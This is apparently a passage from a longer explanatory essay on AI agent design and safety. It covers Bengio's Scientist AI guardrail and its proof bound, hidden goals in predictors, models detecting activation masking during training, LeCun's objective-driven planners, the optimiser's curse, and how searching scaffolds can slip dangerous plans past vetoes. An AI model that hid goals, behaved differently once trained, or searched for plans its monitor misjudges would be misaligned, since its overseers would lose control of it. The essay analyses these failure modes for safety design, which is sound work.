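logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α.

Designers choose which harm the guardrail checks for and set the threshold α. If α = 1, the guardrail blocks any answer that it expects to multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. An answer that raised the chance of a laboratory accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would add 2.3 to the log-odds, so the guardrail would block it. But an answer that raised the chance from 20% to 40% would add only 0.98, so the guardrail would allow it, even though it would cause far more accidents. Designers would need a much lower threshold for common harms than for rare ones.

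Small increases can also accumulate. Twenty answers that each added 0.1 to the log-odds would all pass, but together they could raise a 1% risk to 7%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase. They have to assume that the guardrail would keep even a perfectly honest predictor within this limit. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but withholding a flood warning would not be cautious.

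The same check could apply to the actions of other AI systems, which is what Bengio has in mind when he describes the predictor as a guardrail for agents that people don't trust. The guarded system is still an agent, but the hope is that the part that judges its actions isn't trying to bring about any particular result.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The posterior may be honest, but real training never quite reaches it, and it might stop at a predictor that is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with never answering. They prove that at every step of training,

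P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when a vast number of randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their loss J. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors in any band, at any step. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would produce a dangerous predictor.

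The proof is short. By definition, training can't raise the dangerous share of any band above C_bad × R_shell, so the share across all bands can't exceed that either. The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking the two factors are small.

They argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many mistakes that all point the same way. In their example, a predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, the predictor would have to wrongly judge 10,000 responses safe. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

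Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number could be very different without independence. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1 predictor in 100 had that flaw, the share would be 1 in 100.

They also give a geometric argument, which treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. If the space has a million dimensions, 100 of them matter for a particular harm, and all directions are equally likely, then on average 0.01% of the squared error falls in the harmful dimensions. The chance that more than 1% does is below 10^−7,800. They acknowledge that the estimate weakens if networks err more easily in the harmful directions than in others.

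The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about consequences, so it would make dangerous predictors more common only if something it does respond to, such as the size of the errors or the shape of the loss, happened to correlate with danger.

This second factor matters more than one might think from the size of the numbers for R_shell. Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate how rare agentic predictors are. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a player has to find 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Yet AlphaGo wins, because its training rewarded winning. The rarity of agentic predictors among random networks gives no protection if training selects for them, so the argument depends on the Scientist AI's training not selecting for dangerous ones.

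Bengio and colleagues have not measured either factor, and they acknowledge that neither can practically be computed directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The low-loss bands, where a useful predictor would be, are also the hardest to sample, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

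A simpler result does not involve C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe if the guardrail is adequate for the posterior. The result does not establish whether a particular finite training run is safe.

### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no algorithm for it. Their safety argument does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also considers only one predictor at a time. And it measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a predictor could count as safe and still cause harm if the dataset contains too little evidence of some hazard.

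They report no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press statement, mentions proposed tests of the assumptions and describes the argument as a formal case rather than an absolute guarantee. It also claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is too strong for an argument whose two main quantities are unknown. Fornasiere and colleagues' overview describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

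### Goals hidden in the network

A predictor of human behaviour has to represent how people plan, so it may contain much of the machinery of an agent. As with mesa-optimisers, the worry is that training could accidentally attach a goal to that machinery. In one online debate, a writer argued that the best predictor of a varied world would pursue goals, because goal-seeking systems are general. A commenter replied that engineers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by locking up an agent and asking it to guess.

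Bengio and colleagues answer that the source of the problem doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, a hidden optimiser would have to make the predictor deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way on many safety questions. Such coordinated deviations are rare, the objective penalises them, and nothing in training rewards their effects. The Explainer should also make them harder to hide, because the system must give the reasons for an answer, and the predictor checks the probability of each one.

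The weak point is again the assumption that coordinated errors are rare. A fairly short program with a goal and a planner could produce 10,000 coordinated errors, and the compression argument gave some reason to think that training favours short programs. Bengio and colleagues can reply that this program would have to be added to an accurate predictor and would only make its answers worse. That is a good reply for questions that training covers, and they require training to give substantial weight to safety questions. The reply is weaker if the network can behave differently after training.

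Researchers at LawZero found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when somebody had masked some of their activations or added noise to them, often with perfect accuracy. Engineers sometimes use such masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use masking to recognize that it is being trained. The experiments used ordinary language models, not the Scientist AI, and detecting a disturbance is very different from exploiting it.

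A related problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Bengio proposes a partial solution, which is to trust the predictor only when it is confident. The predictor labels each statement true, false or unknown. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers should become reliable, though it might still answer "unknown" to something it could have worked out. Because future harm is rarely certain, people would ask whether its probability lies within some range, such as 0.90 to 0.95, which is either true or false given the data. If the predictor can't confirm that the risk is below a set limit, the system doesn't act. This makes it less harmful when the predictor fails to report a danger, but it doesn't help if the predictor is confidently wrong.

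### Cost and outside critics

The Scientist AI could be expensive. Developers would have to contextualise an enormous amount of text and train a new network, because Bengio and colleagues do not want to start from an existing language model that has already learned to imitate people. Averaging over many explanations would also slow each answer. The researchers argue that the system could in principle match a language model with the same architecture, data and computing, because the contextualised data still contain everything a language model learns from, but they have not tested this.

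A more basic criticism is that good science requires experiments. One online critic argued, much as Gwern does, that LawZero's system will always trail systems that can explore. The critic added that data collected without intervening isn't enough to determine what causes what. If the bakery sells out on days with a high forecast, for instance, the forecast may have caused the rush, or it may have correctly predicted holiday demand. Commenters replied that a system can learn a lot from the order of events and from how people describe causes. The dataset would also include the results of experiments that people have already run.

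This answers the claim that a predictor can learn nothing about causes, but not the claim that it will learn more slowly than an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI will average over them and not seek a new experiment. If one theory gives a drug a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 10%, the system will answer 50% until somebody runs a trial. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or scaffold code can search, run tools and collect data while the predictor stays neutral. If the predictor had to be trained on each result before suggesting the next experiment, this could take far longer than letting an agent learn as it goes. The delay would be much smaller if the predictor could use new results as context for its next answer, which Bengio and colleagues also allow.

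The same critic worries, as Armstrong did about tools, that a successful Scientist AI might answer a question about curing cancer with a plan to build an agent. A predictor without goals could still give this answer, because it may be true that the agent would probably find a cure. The guardrail should block the answer if it predicts that the agent would cause the harm that designers specified, but it can't be relied on for harms they left out.

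For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and none about how agents behave, so that nobody can ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. But this restriction would also exclude questions about how customers will respond to a price or voters to a policy, which are among the forecasts people would most like to have.

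## Writing options and evaluation into the design

If people want a system that acts rather than only predicts, its designer has to choose between building its options and evaluation as separate, readable parts and leaving both to training. For most tasks where a mistake could do serious harm, it is better to write down the goal, the permitted commands and a final check before each action, and to leave perception and prediction to training. But this protects people less than it seems to, because searching through many options tends to find the ones the system has misjudged.

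### Four couriers

Suppose the courier robot moves to a hospital, where it has to use cameras to navigate crowded corridors. Engineers could build it in four ways.

The engineers could train it end to end, using a single network that takes in the camera images and the destination and outputs motor commands. They would reward the network for deliveries. It might compare routes somewhere in its layers or rely on habits like the Q-learner's, and nobody can tell which by reading the code.

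They could also use the "objective-driven" design of Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. LeCun (2022) divides a machine into six modules, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, such as taking a blood sample to the laboratory.
2. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and short-term memory stores states along with their costs.
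3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states it would lead to.
4. The cost module turns these predictions into a single number, the machine's "discomfort".
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower that number. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

A third possibility is to put a language model in a loop, as in ReAct. When the model writes a request, such as "go to ward 3", the code around it, called the scaffold, checks the request against a list of permissions before carrying it out. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and code after Descartes, who divided mind from body. The code contains the permissions, memory and stopping rules, which reach the model only if the code writes them into the model's input.

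Finally, the engineers could write code that calls a pure predictor such as the Scientist AI. The code lists some plans and uses the predictor to estimate each plan's probability of getting the sample there on time and of hurting somebody. It discards any plan whose probability of harm is above a set limit and ranks the rest by a written formula. Bengio and colleagues want any agency that a system needs to be in auditable code of this kind. Their predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to guide its answers over a long period.

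| Design | Options | Evaluation | How to change the goal | What a veto can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | All motor commands | In the weights | Retrain, unless the goal is an input | The next movement |
| Planner with a world model | Sequences of listed commands | Written cost, often with a learned part | Edit the cost | The predicted results of a whole plan |
| Language model in a loop | Listed tools, with almost any text as input | In the weights and the model's written reasoning | Edit the instructions | Each request |
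| Code that calls a predictor | Plans listed by the code | Written formula applied to predictions | Edit the formula | The predicted harm from each plan |

### What the designer gains

An owner can read a written objective and change it without retraining anything. Suppose patients complain about the robot's noise at night. One route takes 12 steps, 3 of them past the bedrooms, and another takes 16 steps and avoids the bedrooms. The planner minimizes the number of steps, so the owner can add a penalty for each step past a bedroom and work out the effect before the robot moves. A penalty of 1 makes the totals 15 and 16, and the robot keeps to its old route. A penalty of 2 makes them 18 and 16, so the robot takes the other route.

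With an end-to-end network, engineers would probably have to change the reward, retrain the network and test whether it still did everything else properly. Some networks take instructions as input, which avoids retraining, but the owner then depends on how the network learned to interpret them. The same is true of a language model in a loop, which may also keep habits from its training, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

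A designer can also limit the list of commands. If the robot has no command for locking doors, none of its plans will include locking the caretaker out. But this only helps if each command is narrow. A language model whose only tool runs any program can do almost anything with that one command. Harmless commands can also add up to something harmful. For example, a robot that can only move can still block the caretaker's door by parking in front of it.

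It therefore helps to check whole plans as well as single commands. In a planner, the obvious place for this check is between choosing a plan and carrying it out. A veto on an end-to-end network has to be based on the next movement alone, possibly within a few milliseconds. A veto on a language model can also be based on the model's stated reasons, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that these may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its output.

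LeCun makes a stronger claim for his own design. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he told Newsweek that people can give these world models goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Such a planner does choose its actions by the stated objective, but that is reassuring only if the objective is right and the predictions are accurate. Much of the original worry about AI was that a machine would do nothing except pursue a badly chosen goal.

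### Objective-driven AI in 2026

LeCun's full design, which would plan at several levels of detail, has not been built yet. *VJEPA* (2026) describes it as a blueprint that doesn't specify a concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

Researchers have built simpler versions using a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called its representation. A predictor then learns to work out the next representation from the current one and an action. (The encoder could make this trivially easy by giving every image the same numbers, so the training has to prevent that.) To set a goal, an engineer can supply a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise a cost such as

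d(ŝ₁, g) + … + d(ŝ_H, g),

where g is the representation of the goal, ŝ_t is the predicted representation after t actions and d is the distance between the two. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), planners of this kind have shown promising but limited performance.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract of V-JEPA 2, which reports one of the better results. The developers trained a world model on less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories could then use it to pick up and place objects, although the developers had collected no data from the robots in either lab. But in June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that recent papers from LeCun's circle showed that current models are brittle.

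LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop this approach. Its chief executive has said the project starts with fundamental research and, unlike a typical applied AI start-up, can't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs says its systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails" but doesn't explain how the guardrails will work.

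The objective in a JEPA planner is also hard to interpret. An engineer can understand the instruction to get close to g, but the distance between two lists of learned numbers has no obvious meaning. A room on the other side of a wall might count as close even if the robot needs 12 steps to reach it. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, points out that JEPA produces no readable images and that its representations are opaque to any program that hasn't been trained to interpret them. To enforce a rule such as "stay a metre away from patients", engineers would need another trained network to locate the patients from these representations. AMI's models are designed to leave out unpredictable details, which makes prediction easier, but the objective can't penalise harm to anything they leave out.

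Other world models produce predictions that people can look at. PAN 2, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, also predicts in an internal representation but then turns the result into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). A nurse could watch a plan's predicted effects before approving it, but she couldn't do this for 10,000 plans.

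### The optimiser's curse

When a planner compares many options, the one it picks will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose every route to the laboratory takes 20 steps, and the planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 steps. The best-looking of 10 routes will seem to take about 17 steps, and the best-looking of 10,000 will seem to take about 12.

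More generally, if all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of 10 options is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. For 100 options the figure is 2.5, and for 10,000 it is 3.9. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It happens even when each estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was in its favour.

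In this example the curse does no harm, because every route takes 20 steps anyway. It matters more when the planner understands some options worse than others. Suppose the planner knows that the usual route takes exactly 20 steps. An unfamiliar route takes 24, but the planner's estimate of it again has an error of 2 steps. The planner will mistake this route for the shorter one only about 2% of the time. With 100 such routes, at least one will look shorter than the usual route about 90% of the time, and the planner will take it.

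A learned world model can easily produce this situation. Rohin Shah speculated that such a model makes good predictions only about states and actions it was trained on. A search for the best plan would then find either something familiar or a nonsense action that the model mistakenly rates highly. He was trying to explain why, given enough data and computing power, systems that planned with a learned model did worse than systems that learned their actions directly.

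Planning with learned models has worked better since then. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, learned its own models of board games and Atari games and planned with them very successfully. But it could play millions of games, so training could correct the model errors that its search found. A hospital robot whose model misses a glass door could plan a route through it, and may not get another try after the collision.

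End-to-end training is also subject to the curse, because it selects whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of a fault in the scorer. But this selection ends with training, and engineers can then test the resulting network, whereas a planner searches again in every new situation.

One partial remedy is to have a second model score the winning plan again. Its estimate will be right on average if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, but two models that learned from the same records will often share mistakes. Another is for the planner to pick at random from the best-looking tenth of its options. With 10,000 equally good options, this would lower the expected overestimate from 3.9 standard deviations to about 1.8, but it would give up some quality when the options differ.

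A veto has the same weakness. Suppose a planner generates 10,000 dangerous plans and its guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 1,000. About ten dangerous plans will get through, and if ignoring people's safety saves time, the planner will probably choose one of them. The Scientist AI has this problem too. The argument for its safety assumes that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but a scaffold that searches through enough plans can find one where the predictor's errors happen to be in the same direction. It would therefore be wise to limit the number of plans such a scaffold considers.

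### Objectives and learned parts

An objective can be easy to read and still be wrong. If the hospital penalises the robot for touching people, the planner may make it sound its horn to clear the corridor faster. Somebody has to notice this before the hospital can add a penalty for noise, which is easy to do because the objective is written down.

LeCun's design deals with this partly by making one piece of the cost permanent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that an "intrinsic cost", which training can't change, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a violation of a hard-coded constraint. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future values of this cost. In a simplified form, a planner that looks H steps ahead would minimise

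c(s₁) + … + c(s_H) + V(s_H),

where c is the intrinsic cost and V is the critic's prediction of everything after that. If the robot looks 10 steps ahead on a trip of 100 steps, the written cost applies directly to the first 10 and the critic has to stand in for the other 90. An engineer can read c, but V is a trained network.

LeCun has claimed that this architecture would make AI controllable and steerable. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an online critique, argues that it might, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost. That seems right, and it applies to every design with a written objective. A fixed cost prevents training from weakening a good rule, but it also keeps a bad rule in place until an engineer replaces it.

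The learned parts may also have implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. This depends largely on how engineers train them. If they adjust a world model only to make its predictions more accurate, training does not directly reward predictions that push the planner towards a particular result. If they adjust it according to how many parcels the robot delivers, training will favour any error that increases deliveries. The model might learn to understate the risk of hurrying past patients, without any change to the planner's written cost function.

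A trained component can influence the choice through the options it proposes. Suppose a language model suggests three routes for a robot and a readable formula picks the shortest. If the model has learned to avoid the caretaker, it can leave out every route that passes his office. The formula and all the estimates will be correct, but the robot will still avoid him.

### Why training absorbs hand-built parts

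Trained systems have often outperformed systems with hand-built structure. Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay that in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His argument is a good reason not to write a world model by hand, but it is a weaker objection to an explicit search, because he named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from extra computing power. AlphaZero, for example, combined a hand-written search with a learned evaluation.

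Written interfaces also have drawbacks. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a "symbol bottleneck": everything that passes between the model and the surrounding code has to fit into text or some other fixed format. A person walking on a wet floor continually adjusts to the feel of it, while the hospital robot's language model might get only the words "floor: wet". Engineers could add more detail, but they would have to know in advance which details matter.

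Small changes to the format can also change what a model does, even if the task stays the same. A model may therefore look less capable than it is because its tools are badly designed, and fixing a minor flaw in them can greatly improve its performance. A safety test with one scaffold may thus provide little evidence of how the same model would perform with a better one.

Developers can reduce these problems by training the model on long tasks with its tools. The model then learns which tool to use, when to stop and what to write down, so the code handles less. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless people deliberately resist it, and contrasts it with services such as the Scientist AI, which leave control with people. Written limits can still restrict what a trained model is able to do, but the model's weights increasingly determine how it interprets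 those limits and whether it looks for ways around them.

### Agency as a setting

Perhaps designers could leave agency inside the network and still control how much of it there is. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and adjusting three properties of a language model agent:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently it keeps the same preferences across different tasks.
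- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by trying new approaches when the first ones fail.

For each property, they would train one probe to read it from the model's activations and another to find a direction, v, that changes it. A user would set an "agency slider" to a target between −1 and 1. A controller would then apply

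h ← h + αv

to the activations h at selected layers, adjusting α until the first probe's reading reached the target. The idea builds on an earlier dashboard that lets people see and change what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their age or education.

If this worked, regulators could require tests at particular settings and cap the settings for everyone, with lower caps for sensitive industries. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest high persistence with low rigidity and low independence. The courier's planner already behaves like this, since it persists within a delivery but readily accepts a new destination.

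They have not tested the proposal, and it may not work as described. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, but long tasks consist largely of getting past obstacles, so turning down persistence would probably make an agent worse at them. The controller also adjusts the model until the reading is right, which doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. They plan to reduce this risk by choosing the layers where a change has the largest effect on new tasks, but a model could still behave as intended on those tasks and differently elsewhere.

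Developers can already use cruder settings, such as a maximum of 50 tool calls, a spending limit or a short list of permitted websites. These are more dependable for now because they don't require anyone to interpret the agent's activations, but they don't change what the agent would try to do without them.

### Which design for which task

End-to-end training suits fast physical skills, such as balancing, gripping and steering around a trolley. These depend on details that are hard to write down, and the robot has to react too quickly to spend long comparing plans. Engineers also need to be able to let the robot fail during training, either in simulation or somewhere it can't hurt anyone. End-to-end training is a poor choice for deciding where the robot should go, because the owner will often want to change that and know in advance what the change will do.

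A planner with a stated objective is better when people can describe success in a few terms and reliably predict the results of actions. Routing parcels fits this well. Industrial process control, which AMI Labs mentions as a use, may also fit if the plant stays within conditions the world model was trained on. Healthcare, another of AMI Labs' intended uses, fits less well because it is much harder to write down everything that matters to a patient.

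A language model in a loop is the most practical choice for varied office and software work, particularly if people can test the results and undo mistakes. LeCun is sceptical of such agents, and said in an April talk reported by Brown University (2026) that almost none of them could predict the outcomes of their actions. But Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks much of the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. This is a large exception, since most of the long tasks in METR's measurements involve software. His criticism is more convincing for work in the physical world, where a robot that breaks something can't undo the damage.

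Code that calls a predictor would be best for decisions that are rare and serious enough to justify a slow answer, such as whether a laboratory should run a risky experiment. It could also check the plans of other agents. The code would need a short list of options and a clear description of the harm to avoid. Nobody has yet shown that the predictor can be built as intended.

The hospital courier could combine several of these designs. A trained network could steer and brake, a planner could choose the route, and a language model could turn "take this to whoever is on call" into one of the listed destinations. The planner's goal would stay readable because the trained network would control only steering and braking. Much of this benefit would be lost if the engineers later trained all the parts together to maximise deliveries. The planner would still have its written goal, but each part might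 have learned to increase deliveries in ways that goal doesn't cover.
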